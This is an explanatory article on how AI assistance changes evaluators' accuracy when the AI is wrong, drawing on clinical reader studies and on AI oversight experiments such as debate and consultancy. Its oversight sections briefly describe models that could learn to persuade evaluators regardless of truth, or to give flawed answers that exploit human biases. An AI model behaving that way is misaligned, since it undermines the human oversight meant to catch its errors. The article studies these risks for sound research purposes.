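# Conditional accuracy of AI-assisted evaluators: what clinical reader studies teach about overseeing AI

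## AI-assisted evaluators in medicine and in AI oversight

Many people now judge difficult cases with help from an AI system. A radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked suspicious spots. A rater checking a chatbot's answer for factual errors sees a second model's assessment of that answer. The *evaluator* is the person who makes the final judgment, and the *assistant* is the AI that gives the evaluator advice, evidence or arguments. Researchers usually measure their joint performance by *headline accuracy*, the share of all cases the evaluator judges correctly. Headline accuracy can rise while the evaluator gets worse at noticing when the assistant is wrong.

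Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found this with 416 paid raters and 3,957 test items. Some items asked whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, some concerned deceptive behaviour by a model, and others were factual questions. Every item had a known answer, and three raters voted on each. Without AI help, these committees got 62.5% right. In another condition, Google's model Gemini broke each item into subtasks, completed those it was confident about, left the rest to the rater, and then combined the results into an answer for the rater to review. Committees with this help got 64.5% right.

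Gemini on its own got a little over a third of the items wrong. On those items, the unassisted committees were right 36.2% of the time and the assisted committees 21.8%, so committees caught about 520 of Gemini's mistakes without its help and about 315 with it. The assisted committees did better on items that Gemini had answered correctly, by enough to raise average accuracy by two points. That is a good trade if the goal is overall accuracy, but a poor one if the committees are there to catch the model's mistakes. On detailed plans that were actually unsafe, committee accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9% with assistance.

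The study has weaknesses as causal evidence. Shi and colleagues recruited separately for each condition and have no record of random assignment, so differences between the participants may explain some of the drop. "Wrong" also describes Gemini's answer when tested alone, which may differ from the advice a particular rater saw. On two of the eight datasets, the version tested alone could search the web, but the version assisting raters could not. Still, raters often had little to do except review. On one dataset, 96% of the subtasks were already filled in when raters received them.

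Such results may reflect what psychologists call *automation bias*. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe it as assuming that a machine's solution is correct and paying too little attention to information that contradicts it. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues used the term in 1998 in a study of highly automated aircraft cockpits. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour whatever fits an existing belief, wherever the belief came from. *Over-reliance* means following the assistant when it is wrong, which can have causes other than bias. For example, an evaluator who cannot check the advice may follow it for lack of anything better.

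### The clinical reader study

Medicine has an established method, the *reader study*, for testing whether software helps clinicians interpret cases. Researchers collect cases whose true diagnosis they know and ask clinicians, the readers, to interpret them with and without the software. The difference between the two sets of readings is the software's measured effect.

Testing the software alone would be cheaper, but it would not measure how accurate clinicians are when they use it. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) contrasts diagnostic AI with older instruments such as laboratory analysers. An analyser supplies a value for the clinician to interpret, whereas diagnostic AI supplies an interpretation that goes straight into the clinician's own deliberation. Sánchez concludes that researchers have to test the clinician and the system together,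 because an accurate model does not guarantee that the clinician using it will be accurate.

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images. It recommends studies in which several readers each interpret many cases. In the fullest version, every reader interprets every case both with and without the software. The order of reading depends on how clinicians will use the product. If it is meant as a second look, readers interpret each case without the marks and see them immediately afterwards. If the marks will be on screen from the start, the FDA suggests a crossover design, in which readers interpret half the cases with the software in the first session and without it in the second, and the other half in the reverse order. The sessions should be at least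 four weeks apart so that readers forget the cases.

A known flaw of the second-look design is that readers who expect the software's help soon may be less thorough, or less willing to report an abnormality, on the unaided reading, which makes the software look better than it is. The FDA's remedy is to withhold the software on a random portion of cases and to tell readers whether they will get it only after they complete the unaided reading. Oversight experiments that record a judgment before and after advice have the same problem.

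Every reader study also needs a *reference standard*, the best available determination of each patient's true condition. It may be a biopsy, a later scan or the opinion of expert clinicians, who should not be among the readers. Researchers usually compare the readers' answers with this standard to compute sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom readers call positive, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom they call negative. Both measures group cases by the patient's condition, not by whether the software was right. The FDA asks for separate results by factors such as lesion type and imaging hardware, but its examples don't include whether the software was right.

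Reader studies vary a good deal in scale and purpose. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* involved 61 readers from 53 centres in 17 countries. It divided readers and examinations into six groups, so that each reader judged 60 examinations, once with the AI and once without. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had only nine readers, from residents to experienced neuroradiologists, but it included ten cases in which the AI had raised a false alarm. The investigators kept the readers unaware of the design and first showed them five examples in which the AI was right, partly to build trust in it.

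It is unusual to choose a study's cases by how the software performs on them, and the FDA advises against adding cases for that reason. This advice is sensible when the aim is to estimate a product's ordinary benefit, but if the software is good, a study that follows it will contain few of the software's errors.

### The same arrangement in AI oversight

Oversight research uses nearly the same setup. An AI, the *overseen model*, produces an answer, some code or a course of action. An evaluator judges that output, often with an assistant, and the researchers compare the judgment with a reference answer. *Cognitive Science*, from the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes a similar problem. It assumes that the model has more knowledge about the task than its human raters, and that the quality of its outputs can be determined in principle, even if it isn't immediately apparent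 to anyone. Other AI agents may advise the raters.

| | Clinical reader study | Oversight experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Clinician | Rater or debate judge |
| Assistant | Detection or diagnostic software | A model that offers advice, evidence or arguments |
| What the evaluator judges | A patient's scan or record | The output of the overseen model |
| Source of the reference answer | Biopsy, follow-up or expert clinicians | Expert labels or an answer key |
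| Use of the judgment outside the study | Care of the patient | Training, evaluation or monitoring of a model |

The last row explains why human judgments of AI output matter. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model towards the outputs that raters prefer, so the model also learns from the raters' mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, add that human judgments are also used to evaluate and monitor models. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgment at every stage of AI development and use, from choosing training data to auditing systems and monitoring them in use. An error missed during monitoring may let one bad action through, but an error missed during training rewards the behaviour, and the model may then produce more of it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022),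 in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worried that without careful checking, a model might learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but contain flaws that exploit human biases.

As tasks get harder, people eventually become unable to judge answers unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe three levels of difficulty. People can do some tasks themselves, and a model can learn those by imitation. Other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are too hard for people to do, but they can still judge the result. On harder tasks, a person may be unable to tell whether an answer is right even after an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to spot. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of AI safety research is hard to supervise, and that handing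 it to AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments of safety, even if no agent is attempting sabotage.

A separate difficulty is that, as AI agents carry out longer chains of actions, people cannot approve each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists AI-assisted oversight as one alternative, alongside batch review and approval at fixed checkpoints.

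The general problem is called *scalable oversight*, a term that covers both difficulties. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making effective use of limited human attention. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Jain and colleagues prefer *amplified oversight* for the second meaning, because "scalable" can also suggest just getting through more items. Most of the evidence comes from experiments. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Radiology software, by contrast, is already regulated and sold.

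### What the assistant contributes

Assistants differ in how much of the judging they leave to the evaluator. They leave the least when they give a *suggested verdict*, an answer that the evaluator accepts or overrules. The verdict sometimes comes with reasons and a confidence score.

A *critique* is a written claim that the output under review has a particular flaw, and the evaluator has to decide whether the flaw is real. Saunders and colleagues justify this method by analogy with programming, where confirming a bug is easier than finding one. Critics can also raise false alarms. On the critique task, the researchers made their model name a flaw even when the answer was perfect, and they used a separate score to judge whether a critique was needed.

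*Retrieved evidence* is source material with no conclusion attached, such as search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant with separable outputs, so they could show raters the evidence without the verdict. The assistant still chooses what to quote, so the evidence can also mislead, and the researchers warned raters of this.

In *consultancy*, one AI argues for one answer to a question, and the human judge can usually question it before deciding. Experimenters normally assign the answer so that the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *open consultancy* for a version in which the consultant picks its own side, so it defends a wrong answer about as often as the model would normally get the question wrong.

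In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed it on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, one debater recommends a holiday in Bali, the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether the passport would arrive in time, and can ignore everything else about Bali.

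*Routing* instead changes which cases people see. In the version Jain and colleagues call hybridization, the AI's rating stands whenever its confidence is above a threshold, and people judge the remaining cases, with or without one of the kinds of help above. If the AI is confident but wrong, its error stands because no person reviews the case.

### When the assistant is the model under judgment

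An oversight assistant may be the same AI whose output it helps people judge, whereas a diagnostic AI may misread a patient's disease but did not cause it. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people assessed answers from gpt-4-0613 with help from the same model, which in one study also guided their research into its own claims. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write both the summaries and the critiques. The UK institute's specification is more cautious on this point and assumes separate assistants that are less expert than the model they help to judge.

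One argument for using the same model in both roles, from Saunders and colleagues, is that any mistake the model "knows about" when it answers should also be available to it when it criticises. By the same reasoning, the model will probably miss other mistakes both times, so the evaluator gets the least help where it is most needed. Training can also reward the model for persuading the evaluator, whether or not it is right, a problem with no counterpart in a radiologist's assessment of a tumour. In the original form of open consultancy, which the researcher Fabien Roger described in 2024, the reward depends on how likely the evaluator thinks the model's chosen answer is to be correct.

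When a model defends its own answer, it is both the assistant and the source of the output under review, so the assistant is wrong exactly when the output is wrong. A separate critic or fact-checker can correctly identify a bad output as bad, or mistakenly judge a good one to be bad.

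## Accuracy split by whether the assistant was right

*Conditional accuracy* is evaluators' accuracy computed separately for the cases where the assistant was right and the cases where it was wrong. Researchers sort the cases into these two groups by running the assistant on every case and comparing its answers with the reference answers. They then compute accuracy in each group for judgments made with the assistant and for judgments made without seeing its answers, which gives four figures.

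Three differences between these figures have names:

- The *gain* (G) is assisted minus unassisted accuracy on the cases where the assistant was right.
- The *loss* (L) is unassisted minus assisted accuracy on the cases where the assistant was wrong.
- The *gap* is assisted accuracy where the assistant was right minus assisted accuracy where it was wrong.

The gain and the loss each compare two conditions on the same cases, while the gap compares different cases within one condition. Either the gain or the loss can be negative. A negative loss would mean that assistance helped people even when the assistant was wrong.

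Headline accuracy is a weighted average of the two conditional accuracies. If the assistant's error rate is e, then

headline accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy where the assistant is right + e × accuracy where it is wrong.

Subtracting the unassisted headline from the assisted one gives the effect of assistance:

change in headline accuracy = (1 − e) × G − e × L.

With a good assistant e is small, so even a large loss barely moves the headline.

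### An invented example

Suppose that evaluators judge 1,000 cases and the assistant is wrong on 100 of them.

| | Assistant right (900 cases) | Assistant wrong (100 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted accuracy | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| Assisted accuracy | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
| Effect of assistance | gain of 15 points | loss of 30 points | rise of 10.5 points |

With the assistant's help, evaluators' overall accuracy rises from 78% to 88.5%, but the share of the assistant's errors they catch halves, from 60 in 100 to 30. Their total mistakes fall from 220 to 115, while their mistakes on cases the assistant also gets wrong rise from 40 to 70.

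The headline also depends on how many of the assistant's errors the researchers included. If the assistant were wrong on half of the cases, the same conditional accuracies would give a headline of 70% without help and 62.5% with it. The break-even point lies somewhere between error rates of 10% and 50%. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a classifier that was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Among people who got the advice without explanations, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. That small fall is weak evidence of how they would do with the classifier at its ordinary error rate. Conditional accuracies carry over better to a different error rate, though not perfectly, because people may follow an assistant more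 readily if they find it reliable.

Shi and colleagues' study provides a real example of overall accuracy hardly changing with assistance. In one condition, Anthropic's model Sonnet gave raters up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The raters saw the answers in random order, without the model's confidence, and chose one. Committee accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on items that Sonnet got right when tested alone, but fell by 16.1 points, from 36.7% to 20.6%, on items that Sonnet got wrong. Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of items, so the formula gives 0.65 × 7.3 − 0.35 × 16.1, a fall of just under one point, which is close to the observed fall of 0.8 points. The caveats about Shi and colleagues' Gemini results apply here too.

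The weights can also produce a clear overall improvement from a gain and a loss of about the same size. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets, four of them medical, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. Its estimates imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy still rose by about three points, because the AI was right more than three times as often as it was wrong.

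Evaluators can reach the same overall accuracy by responding to the AI's recommendations in very different ways. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works through the possibilities for an AI that is right on seven cases out of ten. An evaluator who accepts all ten recommendations scores 70% and catches none of the errors. An evaluator who overrides the three wrong recommendations and three of the right ones also scores 70% but catches every error.

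### Why the gap is not the loss

It is tempting to read the gap as the harm done by bad advice. In the invented example, assisted evaluators are right on 95% of cases where the assistant is right and 30% where it is wrong. The gap is 65 points, yet the loss is only 30. Rearranging the definitions shows where the rest comes from:

gap = (unassisted accuracy where the assistant is right − unassisted accuracy where it is wrong) + G + L.

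In the example, that is 20 + 15 + 30. The gain is part of the gap, so an assistant that helps more when it is right will have a wider gap, other things being equal. The 20 points of unassisted difference arise because the cases an AI gets wrong are often harder for people too.

Now suppose a different team of evaluators starts out less able to spot the assistant's errors. Without help, they are right on 85% of cases where the assistant is right and 30% where it is wrong. With help, they score 95% and 30%. Their gap is also 65 points, and at an error rate of 10% their headline accuracy with help is also 88.5%. But their loss is zero, because they miss 70% of the assistant's errors with or without its help. A researcher who had only the assisted results could not tell the two teams apart.

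Differences in difficulty this large do occur. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) compiles seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. It includes counts of every combination of right and wrong answers, so the four accuracies can be calculated by treating the clinicians' first answers as the unassisted arm. In all seven studies, the first answers were less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong. The difference was about one percentage point for fractures on spinal X-rays and 39 percentage points for inflammatory lesions in the small bowel.

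In one of the seven studies, 21 medical professionals read electrocardiograms (ECGs) with a simulated AI. Before advice, they were right on 71% of readings where the AI was right and 33% where it was wrong. After advice, the figures were 83% and 29%. Accuracy where the AI was wrong therefore fell by about 4 points. Treating the 54-point gap after advice as the harm would overstate the harm more than tenfold.

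The oversight data look similar. Shi and colleagues' unassisted committees were right on about 76% of the items Sonnet got right and 37% of those it got wrong, a gap of about 40 points. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the gap was about 63 points. Unlike in the ECG study, a substantial loss of accuracy remains after accounting for the unassisted gap.

Results from Berger and colleagues also suggest that the same cases are hard for people and AI. They simulated a procedure in which one person and the AI judge a case separately, and a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. In more than half of those cases, then, the second person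 made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its answer.

A study can include an unassisted condition and still not show how much accuracy people lose by using an AI when it is wrong. In an experiment on a visual reasoning task, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people whose AI came with written explanations agreed with 84.2% of its correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. The low recovery rate may not mean that they relied too much on the AI, because people working alone got only 24.6% of all items right, against 53.5% to 60.5% with the various kinds of AI support. If they would have got about 16% of the AI's error cases right by themselves, they lost no accuracy on those cases. Measuring the loss would require splitting the unassisted results by whether the AI was right on each item.

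A second assisted condition also can't take the place of an unassisted one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice with and without explanations and reported results separately for right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison is a sensible test of whether explanations matter, but it doesn't show whether people would have caught more of the errors without any advice.

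The best baseline is an unassisted arm that judges the same cases, with evaluators either randomly assigned to one condition or completing both in a balanced order. Recording first answers just before showing the advice is cheaper but less reliable. As in second-look reader studies, evaluators who expect help may try less hard the first time, which would make the gain look too large and the loss too small. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that people may anchor on the answer they have just given. Advice would then seem to change less than if evaluators had seen it from the start, making both the gain and the loss look too small. Both problems would reduce the measured loss, so the 4-point loss in the ECG study may be an underestimate.

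### Losses and switching rates

First answers do make it possible to measure something else, which is how often people change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues define two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the evaluator switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the evaluator keeps the right answer.

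Both rates leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measures and explains that in such cases nobody can tell whether a person relied on the AI or kept their own view. Schemmer and colleagues make a similar objection to assisted accuracy. A wrong final answer may mean that the AI's advice led someone to abandon a correct one, or that the person could not have solved the case anyway. This is a fair criticism of the gap. The loss largely avoids it because it subtracts what people get right without help. But it does so for the whole group, so it cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

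In the hotel review experiment, people adopted correct advice that contradicted them (relative AI reliance) 29.6% of the time with plain advice and 38.9% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its prediction. They rejected incorrect advice (relative self-reliance) about 70% of the time in both conditions. Berger and colleagues found similar rates across their datasets, 34% for adopting correct advice and 80% for rejecting incorrect advice. People in these studies mostly kept their first answers, whether the advice was right or wrong.

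Relative self-reliance can be low without a large loss, as two endoscopy studies from Campagner and colleagues' collection show. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video with a real AI tool. In the other, clinicians rated the activity of ulcerative colitis with a simulated AI. The table covers only the judgments on which the AI was wrong.

| | Colorectal lesions | Ulcerative colitis |
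|---|---|---|
| Judgments where the AI was wrong | 2,865 | 869 |
| Right before advice | 1,494 (52%) | 635 (73%) |
| Right after advice | 1,199 (42%) | 546 (63%) |
| Loss | 10 points | 10 points |
| Right first answers abandoned | 540 of 1,494 (36%) | 141 of 635 (22%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 64% | 78% |

When the AI was wrong, the endoscopists judging colorectal lesions gave up right answers much more readily than the clinicians rating colitis, yet accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both groups. One reason is that the endoscopists had fewer right answers to give up. Another is that some clinicians changed a wrong first answer to a right one even though the AI was wrong, 245 times with colorectal lesions and 52 times with colitis. The loss in accuracy is the number of right answers abandoned minus the number of wrong ones corrected, divided by all the cases where the AI was wrong.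 Relative self-reliance excludes the corrections and divides by only those cases where the clinician's first answer was right.

For a check on AI errors, the loss is more useful, since it measures how many more errors get through because of the assistance. It can also be measured when evaluators see the assistant's output from the start, as they often do in practice. Switching rates are better for finding out why errors get through. A low relative self-reliance suggests that evaluators had the right answer and abandoned it after seeing the assistant's output. A change to the interface might help with that, but it probably won't help if evaluators rarely had the right answer to begin with.

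### What papers mean by over-reliance

Someone who follows a usually correct assistant may be acting sensibly, even though the word "over-reliance" sounds like a criticism. The term also has no settled meaning as a measurement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 13 of which reported a figure for over-reliance, under competing views of what counts as over-reliance.

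The colorectal study shows how much the choice matters. The endoscopists had two possible diagnoses, so a wrong final answer on a case the AI got wrong is always the AI's answer. Depending on the definition, their over-reliance could be any of the following:

- **58%**, the share of the AI's errors that ended in a wrong final answer, whatever the first answer was. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view.
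- **36%**, the share of right first answers that the endoscopists abandoned for wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues count only these changes as over-reliance, and the figure is 100% minus relative self-reliance.
- **21%**, the same abandoned answers as a share of all cases where the first answer and the AI disagreed, including those where the AI was right. This is the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix.
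- **85% against 73%**, the share of cases in which the endoscopists' final answer matched the AI's, compared with the share in which the AI was right. Schoeffer and colleagues speak of over-reliance when people follow an AI more often than it is correct.

The loss was 10 points, which none of these figures measures. The 58% comes closest to a conditional accuracy, since it is 100% minus assisted accuracy where the AI was wrong. Like the gap, it has the weakness of including cases the endoscopists would have got wrong without the AI.

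Other papers define over-reliance differently. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) counts a whole item as over-reliance if the AI was wrong, most unassisted people answered correctly and most assisted people did not. This measure is closer to the loss because it has an unassisted baseline and doesn't need first answers, but it doesn't subtract the items on which assistance turned a wrong majority into a right one. Campagner and colleagues use "beneficial over-reliance" for people dropping a wrong answer after correct advice, which others would call a success.

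Some common measures of reliance do not account for whether the advice was correct. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the rate at which people accept advice, the *switch fraction* (how often they change their first answer to match it) and the *weight of advice* (how far they move a numerical estimate towards it). Unless researchers report correct and incorrect advice separately, a rise in any of these could mean that people are accepting more correct advice, more incorrect advice or both.

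## What clinical studies found when the AI was wrong

Several of the best-known studies of wrong AI advice had no unassisted comparison. They show that readers were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but they can't measure how much the wrong advice lowered accuracy compared with working unassisted. Studies that included this comparison are better evidence of harm.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

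In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the UK's NHS breast screening programme to interpret 60 mammograms twice. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, worked unaided in the first round and with a commercial AI tool six weeks later, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The tool scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marks those that score at least 10. The researchers deliberately included many of the tool's mistakes, with 14 cases in which it missed the cancer and another 14 in which it raised a false alarm.

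On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) without the AI to 39% (five or six) with it. The same people read the same cases both times, so differences in reader skill or case difficulty can't explain the drop.

False alarms had the opposite effect. Median specificity on those cases rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, meaning that readers were less likely to call a healthy woman back when the AI had wrongly marked her mammogram. This may be partly because the threshold for a mark was low. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reproduces one of the study's normal mammograms, which the AI marked in three places with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region on it unaided, but only two did with the AI. A reader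 could reasonably take a score of 10 as reassurance, so some of the "wrong" advice may have been closer to right.

One weakness of the study is that everyone read unaided first. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose in the second round, but this would also have happened if readers had simply become more reluctant to call women back. Having half the readers start with the AI would have removed this problem. The eye tracking offers some evidence that the AI was responsible. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixated slightly less often with it (0.44 times a second) than without it (0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also reports that correct AI suggestions did not change how readers fixated. But the difference is small and seems unlikely to explain a 32-point fall on its own.

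Pooling all 28 errors would have hidden most of the effect. Treating the medians as averages, accuracy on the pooled cases would have fallen from about 46% to 39%. A missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary second test, so a single figure for the loss of accuracy across both kinds of error would be misleading here. Taib and colleagues conclude from the difference between the two kinds of error that vendors should set their thresholds to miss fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss the false alarms. They also warn against adding marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

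An earlier pilot found that radiologists were less accurate when the AI made either kind of error. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays came from patients with lung cancer, and the radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists believed they were testing different AI programs, but a member of the research team had chosen every result. These results marked four cancers as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal. The analysis excluded one radiologist who did not fully believe the cover story.

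Without AI, the radiologists failed to follow up on the four cancers 2.7% of the time. When the AI gave wrong advice, they failed between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time, depending on the session. Unnecessary follow-up on the eight healthy patients rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. Bernstein and colleagues also cite an older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which compared readers with and without detection software. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of the readers using it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of those without it.

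| The AI's error | Study | Right without AI | Right with AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | Taib and colleagues | 71% | 39% | 32 points |
| Missed cancer | Bernstein and colleagues | 97% | 67–79% | 18–30 points |
| Missed cancer | Alberdi and colleagues | 46% | 21% | 25 points |
| False alarm | Taib and colleagues | 21% | 39% | −18 points |
| False alarm | Bernstein and colleagues | 49% | 14–20% | 29–35 points |

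All three studies found that accuracy fell substantially on cancers the AI missed, though none measured the loss precisely. The result from Bernstein and colleagues rests on five radiologists reading four X-rays, or 20 judgments per session. The four cancers were also easy enough that the radiologists almost never missed them unaided. A real AI probably misses more of the cancers that people also find difficult, and people have less accuracy to lose on those.

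### Nurses and hospital clinicians

Wrong AI advice can also do harm when people judge a patient's whole condition and not just an image. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods with 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. They did this with no AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. They could always see the patient's vital signs and lab results.

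*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages measure changes in how well the concern ratings separated emergency patients from the others, relative to the separation without AI, so they can't be compared directly with the 32 points of accuracy from mammography. A fall of 100% would mean that the ratings no longer separated the two groups, and a larger fall would mean that concern was higher for safe patients than for emergency patients. The percentages also cover only the AI's most accurate and most misleading predictions, not all its right and wrong ones.

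The AI did poorly on some cases that participants handled easily by themselves. Participants who saw misleading predictions on those cases rated emergencies as non-emergencies and the reverse, even though combining people and AI should in principle let each correct the other's mistakes. Because participants found these cases easy, they had more accuracy to lose than on the harder cases that AI systems usually get wrong.

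In a randomised survey published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked practising hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure. Two of the nine written cases came without AI, to give a baseline. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that a standard AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over the baseline, or by 4.4 points with image-based explanations. Systematically biased models lowered accuracy, as *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* (2023) also records. Clinicians shown biased predictions got 61.7% of the diagnoses right.

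This is good evidence that a bad model can leave clinicians worse off than having no model. It is less useful for estimating the loss from wrong answers, because it compares two kinds of model without separating each model's right answers from its wrong ones, and a biased model can still be right about some patients. Each clinician's baseline also came from different cases, so the comparison is fair only if those cases were about as hard as the rest.

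### Studies without an unaided comparison

The most striking figures come from an experiment that cannot show a loss in accuracy. In it, 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). A supposed AI suggested a grade for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed.

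| Radiologists | Average mammography experience | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| 5 very experienced | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

Other writers have described these gaps as falls in accuracy. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* calls the difference for inexperienced readers "a nearly 60 percent decrease", although it also notes that the researchers did not test radiologists without AI. Sánchez likewise writes that accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect, but treats this kind of evidence as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. That caution is right, because some of those 12 mammograms may simply have been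 hard to grade.

The experiment contains some evidence that the AI influenced people. When it suggested too high a grade, inexperienced radiologists followed it more than the others did. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists. But these scores don't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have graded correctly without the AI.

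Randomly choosing which cases get incorrect advice can rule out case difficulty as the cause of lower accuracy, even without an unaided condition. In a 2022 online experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Each physician received six correct suggestions and two incorrect ones, randomly assigned to the X-rays, so the same X-ray came with correct advice for some physicians and incorrect advice for others. When the advice was explained with a box around the relevant part of the image, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with correct advice and 23.6% with incorrect advice.

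Because the cases were the same whether the AI was right or wrong, differences in difficulty average out, and the 69-point gap is an estimate of the gain when the AI was right plus the loss when it was wrong. The size of each depends on how well the physicians would have done unaided, which nobody measured. If they would have been right 60% of the time, the gain was about 33 points and the loss about 36. At 80%, the gain was 13 and the loss 56. The loss would be zero only if unaided physicians were right on fewer than one in four of these X-rays. That seems implausibly low, since one X-ray was normal and others showed pneumonia or a collapsed lung, so the loss was probably large.

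Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Every radiologist judged the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

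The researchers split part of their results by whether GPT-4 was right. They report how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, counting only the top answer on the ranked list. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. The figure was 25% or 31% with a single diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct, and 63% or 80% with the ranked list.

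These agreement rates don't measure how much accuracy the radiologists lost by using GPT-4. They wrote their diagnoses in free text, so a radiologist who rejected GPT-4's wrong answer could still be wrong, and one working without AI might have made the same mistake as GPT-4. The control group judged the same 20 cases, so its answers could provide a baseline. The sample would still be small, because GPT-4's accuracy rates imply that it was wrong on only four to seven cases, depending on the format.

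### What experience and explanations changed

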